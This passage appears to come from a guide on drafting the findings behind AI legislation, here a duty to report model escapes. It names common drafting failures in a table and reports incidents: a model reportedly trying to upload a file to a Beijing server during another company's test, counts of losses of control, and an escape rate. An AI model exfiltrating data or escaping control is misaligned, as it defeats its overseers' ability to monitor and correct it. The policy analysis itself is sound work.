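The draft lacks a penalty, and it might miss escapes that happen while one company tests another's model. The Vanguard USA reports that Cohere described a closed test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. If such an attempt succeeded, the developer might never hear of it, so a legislature may want to require the tester to report as well.

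### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about the wrong party | The rule would not cover the company or system in the finding | Citing a 2022 drug-design tool to support a law on frontier models |
| Counts without denominators | A total appears with no number of tests, users or months | "Over 80" losses of control, out of an unknown number of runs |
| Stale data | The newest figure predates a new model or a change in practice | Using Mythos 5's 39 percent escape rate to describe Mythos 5.2 |
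| A remedy wider than the harm | Part of the rule has no finding behind it | Using escapes to justify a cap on self-improvement |

If a count of escapes has no denominator, a drafter can still keep it in the record, but only to show that escapes happen, not to compare companies.

A remedy that is wider than the harm is the easiest of these failures to miss, because every finding may be true. A drafter can catch it by writing the number of the supporting finding beside each clause of the bill. In the model record, findings 1 and 2 support the duty to report, finding 3 shows why existing law isn't enough, and finding 4 supports a short deadline. If someone added a power to shut models down, no finding would support it, and the drafter would have to find more evidence or take the power out.
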